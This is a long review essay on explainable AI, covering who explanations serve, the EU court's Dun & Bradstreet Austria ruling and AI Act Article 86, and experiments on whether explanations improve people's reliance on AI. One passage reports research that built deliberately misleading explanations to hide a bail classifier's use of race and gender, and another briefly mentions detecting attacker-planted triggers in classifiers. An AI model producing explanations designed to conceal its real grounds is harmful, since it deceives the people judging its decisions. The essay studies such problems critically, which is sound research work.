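Selective explanations are harder to defend when they come from machines. Participants in Kulesza and colleagues' music study did better with more complete explanations. When a colleague gives only one cause, the listener can usually guess the rest from shared experience, but most people have no such experience of a credit model. Miller's review is good evidence about how people explain things to each other, but researchers need separate experiments to test whether the same habits help someone spot a machine's mistake.

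In *Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (2017), Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg also complained that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) says that projects usually start from an assertion, such as that explanations should be simple, and end with software that implements it, with no evidence that the assertion was right or that the software helps anyone. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a review, repeats that most work in the field relies on researchers' intuitions about what a good explanation is.

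Hind and colleagues at IBM started from the audience. They distinguished people who make decisions with a system's help, such as loan officers, from those whom the decisions affect, such as loan applicants, and expected the applicants to tolerate the least complexity and jargon. In their method, TED, the specialists who label the training cases give a reason with each label. "Refuse: insufficient salary" and "refuse: too much existing debt" become separate categories, and an ordinary classifier learns to predict both the decision and its reason.

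The applicant then gets a phrase that a loan officer might have used. The classifier has learned which reason a specialist would probably give for a case like hers, but it may have based the decision on other information. Explanations often trade fidelity for readability in this way, and an applicant contesting the decision could end up arguing against a reason that had little to do with it.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

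The legal dispute reached the EU's highest court through a case about a mobile phone contract. An operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. She asked how the company had reached that result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out the facts. The company told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that heard her case, this information showed her to have very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had led to the refusal. There were therefore clear signs that the explanation she received was false.

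An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would get the same value. To let her check the result, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The company said it was protecting a trade secret.

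In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy this duty, so a full printout of MYCIN's reasoning would probably have failed.

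The press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it may be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is close to what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. But the person must also be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, so a single sentence about income would probably not be enough. The law therefore requires rules as well as facts, because the company must explain both the principles it applied and their effect on one case.

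Heat maps left lay users unable to tell whether an explanation was accurate, and the ruling also offers an answer to this problem. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the affected person may see. Someone with access to the formula can then compare it with what the company told her. This procedure protects the person only if she complains and persists. An Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019, but more than five years later the Court of Justice of the European Union still had to leave the final decision to the court in Vienna.

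### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so an applicant may fall outside it if a bank clerk looks at a score and then makes the decision herself. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, addresses this case by letting a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

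The right in Article 86 applies against the organisation that uses the system, such as the bank. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right.

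This provision's starting date has become less certain. The Act set it for 2 August 2026, along with most of its other provisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring by 16 months, to December 2027. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun.

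Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on monitoring and remedies, not the one containing the postponed high-risk duties, which suggests that it kept its original date. A bank could reply that the definition of "high-risk" is in the same chapter as those duties, so the right can't start before they do. Even if the bank is wrong, it may have little to tell an applicant until its software supplier has to document how the system works.

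### Who got the explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), by Umang Bhatt and colleagues, reports interviews with people at organisations that used explanation tools. Most of the tools helped machine learning engineers debug their models, and few served the people whom the models affected. This suggests that lay users were not the main audience four years after DARPA's announcement and the adoption of the GDPR, though interviews can't give a precise share and companies may have changed since.

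DARPA's own account of its programme also leaves out the person affected by a decision. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, slides that Turek presented for the agency near the programme's end, sorts users into developers, end users such as service members, and policymakers or regulators. One showcase technique used explanation methods to raise an image classifier's accuracy on photographs of birds from 82.3% to 85.0%. Another helped people find hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in a classifier. A third showed radiologists example scans of collapsed lungs.

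Of the 12,700 participants in the programme's experiments, 10,800 took part unsupervised, for instance on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, and most of them were probably not intelligence analysts. Turek reports that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people do worse.

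Some specialists think this division of audiences is sensible. Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, discusses a draft transparency standard that distinguishes users, bystanders and experts. He concludes that the mathematical methods of XAI are for experts and that ordinary users can have a plain statement, such as "people who listened to this song also liked these".

That may be enough for music, but CK's case, which concerned a refused contract, shows the risk of giving a lay person a separate, simpler explanation that nobody checks against the model.

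### Trust or usefulness

Davis and colleagues think the field has been wrong to measure explanations by whether people trust and accept the output. On their account, the builders of early learning systems used this measure, as in the recommender studies of the 2000s, because they needed a sceptical public to adopt their systems. After 2012 the builders no longer understood their models and wanted explanations for their own use. When they turned back to the public after 2016, they still linked explanations with trust out of habit.

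Some researchers argue that an explanation designed to maximise trust can mislead people about what a system can do, and that trust should come from experience with a system that works. In an experiment they cite, participants expected a system to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

They propose instead to pick a task and measure whether the explanation improves people's performance. One group uses the system with the explanation and another uses it without. Where they can, the researchers should also measure how well people and the machine each do on their own. If the machine alone beats both groups, it may be sensible to automate the task, however much the explanation helped. For an affected person, the task could be to find an error. Researchers could give refused applicants a file with one wrong figure and count how many notice it, with and without the £45,000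 statement.

This history is slightly oversimplified. MYCIN's WHY command began as a debugging tool, and Bilgic and Mooney, whom Davis and colleagues quote on the need for trust, were already measuring usefulness in 2005. The proposal is also closer to appropriate reliance than it sounds, since counting good decisions with and without an explanation measures both usefulness and appropriate reliance.

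The practical advice is still sound, but one part of it suits lay users badly. Davis and colleagues recommend measuring trust only over long periods of real use. A film fan can learn from fifty recommendations which ones to ignore, but a loan applicant may see one decision in several years and has to decide whether to contest it without any experience of the system.

### Why the audience changed

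Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, give three reasons for the revival of explanation research in 2016: researchers needed tools to explain deep networks, the GDPR made explanation a legal question, and industry needed explanations for safety-critical systems. These reasons account for the revival better than for the change of audience, because the first people to need new methods for explaining opaque models were engineers.

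Lay users were given explanations even when systems were not opaque. Film sites did this from around 2000, with fairly simple calculations. In CK's case, the obstacle seems to have been secrecy rather than a score that nobody understood. The court's expert asked for the formula, and the company argued in its defence that it was secret.

New kinds of input account for the form of some explanations, such as highlighted photographs. But they don't account for the best-known explanation for a refused borrower, which is a sentence containing two numbers, because a credit file is a table with named columns.

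Mass use was probably the main reason the audience for explanations changed. MYCIN's builders expected a physician to use the program, and she could explain its reasons in words the patient understood. No such expert interpreted Amazon's output for its customers or the credit score for CK. When a system gives its output directly to the public, or an organisation acts on it without a specialist's judgement, lay people need to be able to understand the explanation themselves.

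Commercial adoption gave companies a reason to explain machine decisions, but only to people whose business they wanted. A shop gains when a shopper accepts its suggestion, but a credit agency gains little by explaining itself to a woman whom a phone company has already turned away. Dun & Bradstreet, the agency in that case, went to court to avoid giving a fuller explanation.

Legal duty matters most for refused customers, because it applies where a company has no commercial motive to explain and lets them ask for reasons that the company would prefer to withhold. It did not start the shift to explanations for lay users, since shoppers had been reading explanations for more than fifteen years before the GDPR took effect.

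## Controlled tests of whether explanations improve reliance

To find out whether explanations help people make better decisions, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without them, using a system that is sometimes wrong. A shop's sales or a court's ruling can show whether explanations persuade customers or satisfy the law, but not whether they improve decisions. Experiments that made this comparison became more common around 2020. Many of the results disappointed people who had expected explanations to help, but one early experiment was a clear success.

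### Photographs and charts of leaves

Yang and colleagues recruited 33 staff at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, 17 of whom had no background in data analysis or machine learning. Each participant acted as a botanist's assistant and decided whether to accept the name a classifier proposed for a leaf, such as hazel. Participants had a reason to want help, because most people can compare two leaves but can't name the species.

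The classifier distinguished ten species and was right 71% of the time. It used 14 measurements of each leaf, such as how elongated it was, not the photograph itself. The explanation program linked each leaf to the known leaves that the classifier treated as most similar. It then followed the shortest routes outward from the new leaf, stopping each one at the first leaf of a different species. The participant saw typical examples of the proposed species and the nearest examples of others. If one of the others looked more like the new leaf, the classifier had probably made a mistake.

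Participants saw the leaves as grey photographs in one session and as rose charts in another, a few days earlier or later. A rose chart is a circular diagram with a petal for each measurement. The examples appeared in a grid with a column for each species, in a tree that followed the routes, in a network with more of the links drawn in, or not at all. Each person judged 27 leaves in each of the eight conditions, which gave 7,128 decisions.

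Yang and colleagues report their effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. These are the comparisons they give as examples:

| | Explanation compared with none | Photographs compared with charts |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance | 0.84 | 1.90 |
| Overreliance | −1.01 | −1.63 |
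| Underreliance | −0.41 (photographs only) | −1.13 |

Both formats reduced overreliance, but the charts had no clear effect on underreliance. People shown photographs as examples made good decisions almost every time. Following every output would have given the right answer for only 20 of the 27 leaves (74%), so the participants were telling right outputs from wrong ones.

The photographs worked better than the rose charts but were less faithful to the classifier. The charts showed the measurements it used, while the photographs contained details it had never received. Yang and colleagues think the photographs worked because they were easy to understand and because people could use those extra details. If so, the participants were mostly checking the answer, which they could do without knowing anything about how the classifier had reached it.

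Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how well they decided. With rose charts, people found the grid easiest to understand and most preferred it, but they made better decisions with the tree. A background in machine learning made no clear difference to decisions, although people without one were more confident.

Participants had an unusual amount of help. After each decision, the screen showed whether the classifier had been right and whether the participant had made a good decision. A patient who photographs a mole doesn't get that feedback until a doctor has examined it. The researchers also told participants beforehand that the classifiers were right about 70% to 90% of the time, so they knew roughly how many mistakes to expect. Participants who saw no examples had the same help, so it can't explain the whole difference between the groups, but examples might be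 less useful to people who never learn when they were wrong.

Yang and colleagues also write that people and the classifier together did much better than either alone. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because nobody had to judge leaves without the classifier's suggestion.

### Explanations that left people no better off

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) got a different result in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Crowd workers used a person's age, occupation and other census details to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first experiment, with 72 workers, some saw the model's confidence in each prediction. They followed the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, as calibrated trust requires, but their predictions didn't become more accurate. People can correct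 a model only where they have knowledge it lacks, and the workers had little to add when the model's confidence was low.

In a second experiment, workers saw a bar chart, similar to a SHAP chart, of how much each detail had contributed to the prediction. The chart had no noticeable effect on calibration or accuracy. When such a chart shows that a person's occupation raised the estimate, a worker still has to know whether it should have.

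In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested models that were readable by design. Across a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's whole formula, including the amount it added for each bathroom or square foot, while others saw only its prediction. The formulas used either two or eight features but gave the same predictions, so any effect on participants could only come from how the model was presented.

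People who saw the short formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a formula were also worse at noticing the model's large mistakes than people who saw only the apartment's features and the prediction. In one test, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to take in.

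This counts against Rudin's case for readable models but doesn't refute it. She was thinking of judges and physicians who have time to study a model before they use it, and a specialist who found the fault once could have the formula changed. For someone estimating one price after another, a formula on the screen may distract from the apartment itself.

Another weakness of earlier experiments was that the system was much more accurate than its users, so anything that persuaded people to follow it, even an uninformative explanation, would improve their results. To avoid this, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose tasks for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* on which people and the system were about equally accurate. More than 1,600 crowd workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test.

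The system's advice helped, and people who had it could do better than either people or the system alone. Adding explanations brought no further gain over showing only the system's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. In terms of the earlier count of 100 outputs, people rejected fewer wrong ones and fewer right ones, and the difference between the two didn't grow.

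### Making people think first

People may accept an explanation as a sign that the system is competent without examining its content. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to prevent this in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it.

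The researchers compared the usual display, in which advice and explanation appear at once, with what they called cognitive forcing. Depending on the design, people had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice, wait for it, or click to get it. These designs reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a clinic that adopted one might mostly benefit the patients with the least need for it.

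Raees and Papangelis report that in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, participants answered before they saw the system's output. Deciding first helps researchers measure the effect of the advice, but it is also one of the remedies that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Participants in those 20 experiments may therefore have relied on the system more sensibly than someone whose phone displays a verdict as soon as she takes a picture.

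### Empty and misleading explanations

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether the mere presence of an explanation reassures people, even if it is empty. Thirty people used a prototype app that recommended food. Some got a real explanation, some got none, and some got a "placebic" one, which had the form of a reason but no information. A placebic explanation might be that the app had chosen a dish because its algorithm had calculated that result.

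The empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to those from real ones. The experiment had about ten people in each group, too few to detect a modest difference, so it doesn't show that the two are equal. But it suggests that a higher trust score is weak evidence of understanding.

In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built explanations to deceive. They trained a bail classifier that used race and gender, which people with legal training would consider unacceptable. They then generated explanations that matched its outputs very closely but cited details that vary with race and gender instead, such as a defendant's postcode. They tested these on people who knew law and criminal justice, and reported that a misleading explanation could increase trust in the classifier 9.8 times.

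The participants were closer to domain experts than to lay users, and their expertise didn't keep them from being misled. They knew which grounds for a bail decision were improper, but they could judge only the grounds the explanation showed them. High fidelity didn't prevent this either because, as Rudin had argued, an explanation can match a model's predictions and still use different information.

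### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who overrelied on AI when given explanations had been behaving quite reasonably. In many experiments, checking an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so a person who didn't want to do the task had no reason to check the explanation either. Their argument challenged the conclusion, easy to draw by 2022, that explanations cause overreliance.

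Five studies with 731 participants tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI by asking people to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations made little difference to overreliance in easy mazes, but a highlighted path reduced it in hard ones. Checking whether a path runs into a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. The reduction was smaller when the explanation was harder to read. Overreliance also fell when people could earn more money for a right answer.

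To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the system is wrong on one maze in five, and a participant would spend 100 seconds of effort to avoid a mistake. Avoiding the risk of following the system without looking is then worth 20 seconds of effort per maze to her on average, so she will do something else only if it takes less than that.

| | Solve the maze | Check the explanation | Follow without checking | What she does |
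|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 5 | 5 | 20 | Solves or checks |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 60 | 10 | 20 | Checks |
| Hard maze, written directions | 60 | 40 | 20 | Follows without checking |

The explanation changes the outcome only in the second row. In the first she would have caught the mistake anyway, and in the third she doesn't use the explanation. If a mistake mattered three times as much to her, the loss from following blindly would be 60, and she would read the written directions too.

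This account fits several of the other results. Yang and colleagues' participants couldn't name a leaf, but they could compare photographs in seconds. Rose charts with unnamed petals took more work. A formula for apartment prices gave people more to read and didn't tell them the right price. Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people be more accurate than the system only to the extent that they let people verify its answer, which most explanations don't do.

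A maze is a very favourable case, however, because it contains the answer and anyone can recognise it on sight. A patient can't tell from a photograph of a mole whether the cells are cancerous, and a credit file doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. A heat map can be quick to look at but give the patient nothing she can check. For decisions like these, the knowledge needed to judge an explanation may matter more than the effort of reading it.

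### Two tests from 2026

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether lay users judge a skin-cancer program more accurately if they first learn about its weaknesses. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses before they collected the data. In October 2025, 418 people from a representative British sample each judged the program's output on 15 skin lesions. Each photograph appeared with a melanoma risk score, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the model, and a saliency map. Participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was.

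Five groups of participants got different introductions before they started. The first saw no examples of the program's output. The second saw confident predictions, the third saw unsure ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal, even though the lesion was the same.

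This warning had some effect on the ratings of individual cases, compared with no examples, but the effect was inconsistent across analyses. On a general trust questionnaire, the differences between groups disappeared once the researchers accounted for how readily people trusted AI to begin with. Whether the examples were flattering made no difference. People's ratings also came no closer to the program's real performance over the 15 cases.

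It is not very surprising that participants didn't learn, because they saw only fifteen lesions and never found out which predictions were right. Yang and colleagues' participants found out after every leaf. Getting no feedback is, however, closer to what happens when people check a mole at home.

Ventura and colleagues also found that experience with the program mattered more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of lesions, and the program did better on some sets than on others. For the ratings of individual cases, the set accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the program's real performance, while the introduction added about 3%. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how well the program was doing.

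Part of the set's effect on error may be arithmetic, though. If everyone always rated their trust at 70, they would be right about a set on which the program was 70% accurate and off by 20 points on a set where it was 50% accurate. The set would then account for much of the error even if nobody had noticed the difference in accuracy. In the study, the set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings.

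Every group saw the same scores and saliency maps, so the experiment can't show whether those helped. It also recorded only ratings, and participants didn't have to decide whether to see a doctor.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, recorded what people chose and compared several kinds of explanation with none. In their study, 236 crowd workers estimated the prices of Dutch houses with a model's help. One group saw SHAP scores. Another saw ordinary counterfactuals, such as that the model would have predicted €50,000 less for a house with 98 square metres of living space. A third saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres. People may learn more about how the model behaves from a range than from a single value.

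In the first part, people saw the model's prediction and the explanation, then gave their own estimate. The table compares the size of their errors with that of the group without explanations, on the researchers' standardised scale. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect.

| Explanation | Difference in error | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
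| SHAP scores | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single-value counterfactuals | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactuals | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

All three kinds of explanation reduced errors a little, but only the interval group did significantly better than people without explanations. The three kinds did not differ significantly from one another, so the results only weakly support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are superior.

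In the last part, people saw the details of 30 houses and chose for each one whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the model. The interval group left it to the model significantly more often than the group without explanations. This was probably sensible, since people's own estimates tended to be less accurate than the model's. But the difference between the groups disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house.

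Participants relied on the model, but the experiment doesn't show that their reliance was appropriate. They chose how much to delegate before they saw the model's estimate, so they had no chance to reject a bad one. The results are useful for understanding how much people would delegate to an automatic valuation service, but they are little evidence of whether people would notice an absurd valuation. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether people's trust was justified.

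### Averages over many experiments

Because single experiments differ in so many ways, a meta-analysis that pools their results should be more reliable. In an early one, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable AI in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people performed better with a system that explained its predictions than with no system. But they performed no better than people who saw the predictions without explanations, so the benefit seems to have come from the predictions.

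A much larger meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Adding an explanation to the AI's output made no significant difference. Combining the two helped when people alone were better than the AI at the task, presumably because they could tell when to overrule it.

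A pooled effect near zero can come from many explanations that do nothing, or from some that help and others that harm, so these averages don't show that every explanation is useless. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect a mix of help and harm. The experiments also mostly measured success as accuracy, which can stay the same while overreliance rises and underreliance falls.

Raees and Papangelis looked more narrowly at experiments that measured appropriate reliance, including some from 2025. They sorted the methods by whether each had improved reliance, but did not pool the figures. They classed cognitive forcing and second opinions as improving reliance. They classed showing similar cases, the most important features, or the AI's uncertainty as having no effect.

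That conclusion about similar cases conflicts with Yang and colleagues' result, but whether similar cases help probably depends on whether the user can see the similarity that matters. Leaves of the same species look alike to anyone, so a person who has never studied botany can reject a bad match. Two loan applicants with similar incomes and debts may still differ in whether they repay.

### Many studies of trust, few of reliance

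Most of the experiments described so far recorded what people did, which is unusual. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found 82 studies in which people used explanations from a working medical AI, and sorted them by what each had measured. Their table lists 29 studies under trust, which they define as perceived confidence in the system's competence, and two under reliance, though their discussion connects a few more with reliance.

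Twenty-three of the 82 studies, including some that also measured trust, measured performance, or how well people did the task with the system's help. Performance is more useful than a trust score, but it doesn't always show how explanations affected people's decisions. If a radiologist's accuracy stays at 85% after a hospital introduces heat maps, she may have ignored them, or she may have started to accept more of the system's right answers and more of its wrong ones.

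Reliance is much harder to measure than trust. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire that takes each participant a few minutes. To measure reliance, they need cases with known answers, including enough on which the system is wrong. Physicians are expensive to recruit, and of the 41 purely quantitative studies in the review, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. If 16 physicians each judge 20 cases and the system is wrong on a tenth of them, each physician sees only two wrong outputs. The study then has 32 chances to observe overreliance, too few to compare two kinds of explanation.

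The studies also differ in whether they recruited experts or lay people. In 75 of the 82 medical studies, participants had formal medical knowledge, partly because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded studies whose participants lacked knowledge relevant to the task. Only three studies examined how people with a medical condition used the explanations. By contrast, the experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed mostly recruited lay people. Researchers therefore know a fair amount about how much physicians say they trust explained systems, and about how people online follow advice on book reviews. They know far less about how patients use explanations when deciding whether to make an appointment.

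Questionnaires can show whether people distrust a system, which a hospital would want to know before buying it, since people who distrust it may never try it. But a higher score does not mean that people will catch the system's errors. Eiband and colleagues' empty explanations would score well on a questionnaire, even though Buçinca and colleagues' most protective designs would score poorly.

### The claim that explanations cannot calibrate trust

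Some researchers now think the whole approach has failed. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) list five false assumptions behind the field in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with more than 40 authors. The fifth is that explanations can calibrate users' trust. They argue that people take an explanation as a general sign of competence, and that merely seeing one can lead them to accept wrong answers.

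Their main evidence is the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, together with decades of research on people's tendency to defer to machines. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which fluent explanations from a language model led people to defer to wrong recommendations. They make an exception for designs that require effort from users, such as by asking them why a recommendation might be wrong.

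*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested how a biased AI affected the diagnoses of 457 clinicians. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the AI gave no explanations, and by 9.1 points when it explained its decisions with heat maps on chest X-rays. The difference of about two points was too small to distinguish from chance. Afroogh and colleagues, who cite the 9.1-point drop, are right that the heat maps didn't help clinicians see the bias, but that figure mostly measures the harm done by the AI's bad advice, not by its explanations.

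Two experiments refute the claim, taken strictly, that explanations cannot improve reliance without cognitive forcing. Photographs of similar leaves reduced both overreliance and underreliance in one, and highlighted paths reduced overreliance in hard mazes in the other. Neither experiment used cognitive forcing.

Afroogh and colleagues could reply that their target is narrower, because they define explainable AI as the use of a second, approximate model or a measure of each feature's importance to explain a model that nobody can read. Yang and colleagues' photographs were neither, and could fairly be described as evidence about the leaf rather than an explanation of the classifier. The conclusion would then be that a display designed to help users check an output can calibrate reliance, while one designed to describe the model usually can't. That difference would matter more to a hospital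 choosing what to put on a patient's screen than which display deserves to be called an explanation.

They propose that qualified experts test and certify AI systems, so that users can rely on them as patients rely on a medicine. Their example is acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors have prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works. This may be the better protection for many lay users. A patient who can't tell the program's good outputs from its bad ones can do no better than follow it every time or not at all, and she can use a trustworthy accuracy figure to choose between the two.

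Even if experts certify that a program is right about 95 moles in 100, she can't tell whether hers is one of the other five. A heat map is unlikely to help. Photographs of similar moles with known diagnoses might, if an untrained person can see the difference between harmless and dangerous moles, but the experiment with leaves can't show whether that's so.

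## Do lay users understand pictures better than words?

Participants in *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?* (Hein, Ullrich and colleagues, 2025) were more satisfied with text than with graphs. This result goes against designers' common assumption that people without training need something to look at. Hein, Ullrich and colleagues had also expected app users to be more satisfied with graphs. They mention that pictures may be easier to take in than sentences and that an app maker doesn't have to translate them.

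In an earlier experiment, *Visual, textual or hybrid*, Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021) compared explanations given as pictures, as text and as a mixture of the two. Lay users preferred the pictures, but they often misread them and did better with the text, which gives designers a reason not to rely on stated preferences alone. Combining pictures and text improved understanding.

Data scientists misread charts too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two common explanation tools, one of which draws SHAP charts. Chromik reports in *Making SHAP Rap* that even these specialists had an inaccurate idea of what the charts meant, and that experienced engineers often took them at face value.

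Chromik tried to make SHAP values readable for lay users by adding written explanations. In his prototype, users played private lenders and looked through a table of loan requests. Red and green cells marked the facts that raised or lowered each applicant's predicted risk of default. Box plots showed how each fact had affected the predictions for other applicants, and a short written explanation appeared when the user pointed at a cell.

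Sixteen people, all with a graduate degree, explored the prototype for 10 to 15 minutes and then tried to predict the program's output for six requests. Eleven thought they understood at least which facts mattered most, but only six of those eleven beat random guessing. Several participants praised the written explanations, and one said the graph was hard to understand on its own. But Chromik did not test a version without text, so we don't know how much the words helped.

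### What the length of a bar means

Finding the longest bar in a chart is easier than knowing what its length measures. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested this with QCancer, a program that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. They compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which replaces only one fact about the patient with a healthy baseline value and records how much the estimated risk changes.

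One of the invented patients is a 65-year-old heavy smoker who has difficulty swallowing. QCancer estimates her risk of stomach or gullet cancer at 31.9%. The middle column below lists the lengths of her Occlusion-1 bars, and the last column is 31.9 minus each length.

| Fact about the patient | Bar, in percentage points | Risk if only this fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | 30.8 | 1.1% |
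| Aged 65, not 40 | 28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | 22.1 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoker | 17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | 11.3 | 20.6% |
| Body mass index of 30.6, not 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% |

The bars add up to about 108 points, more than three times her whole risk, because the facts reinforce one another and taking away any of the big ones removes most of the risk. A patient who reads the top bar as the share of her risk that comes from difficulty swallowing has therefore misunderstood the chart. SHAP bars do add up, but each is an average over many combinations of facts, which is hard to put into a sentence, so Rago and colleagues didn't try to write a text version of SHAP.

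The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Most could name the most important fact, which only requires finding the longest bar or the largest number. Participants then had to choose the correct description of what the percentages meant from four options, one of which was the "share of the risk" reading. The public did no better than chance with either method. The medical students beat chance only with Occlusion-1, with an estimated success rate of about 39%, compared with 25% for guessing.

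People also rated how well they thought they understood, from 0 to 10. Members of the public gave the Occlusion-1 text an average of 6.55 and the chart with the same numbers 5.49. Medical students rated the two versions about equally. Neither group showed a clear difference in trust between text and chart when the numbers were the same.

The public found the text clearer, but whether they understood it better is an open question. Rago and colleagues merged the text and chart groups when they analysed the test, because both had the same correct answer. The SHAP group saw only charts, so comparing SHAP charts with Occlusion-1 text changes the method as well as the format.

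### A lemon tree and an invented disease

Hein and colleagues tested understanding separately for text and graphs. Their 293 participants imagined looking after a friend's lemon tree, which can't survive frost, and checking a weather app to decide whether to leave it outside overnight. Some read that the actual temperature could differ from the forecast by a certain number of degrees. Others saw the same margin as a shaded band around the forecast line, and a smaller group got no explanation. Everyone then did the same with a sleep app that advised getting up half an hour earlier.

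For each app, participants chose the best of four descriptions of how it worked. Those given text explanations were right about 13 percentage points more often than those given graphs, and 24 points more often than those given no explanation. Participants given graphs did better than those given no explanation, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. They rated it at about 6 out of 7 on average, and people who received no explanation rated it about as highly as the others. The correlation between these ratings and the test results was only 0.13, where 0 means no relation.

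This result is limited in two ways. The answer options were written descriptions, so people who had read a sentence could look for the option that resembled it, while people who had seen a band had to put it into words first. The participants, mostly students with an average age of 24, also never had to decide what to do with the tree, and someone who chose the right description of a forecast might still leave the tree out.

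The graphs may also have been unusually hard to read. The gap between text and graphs in how well people felt they understood was wider for the weather app, whose graph showed a range of possible temperatures, than for the sleep app, whose graphs had smiley faces to help people interpret them. Hein and colleagues don't conclude that text is better in general, and they suggest that future studies combine text and graphs.

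Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) did test a combination in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, with numbers that specify how the probability of each event depends on the others. In their example, a beach and a sunscreen may each cause an invented skin disease. People who visit the beach are more likely to use the sunscreen, so learning that someone used it makes it more likely that they visited the beach. In one version of the network, this indirect route adds 32 percentage points to the probability of disease and the sunscreen itself subtracts 4, for a net rise of 28.

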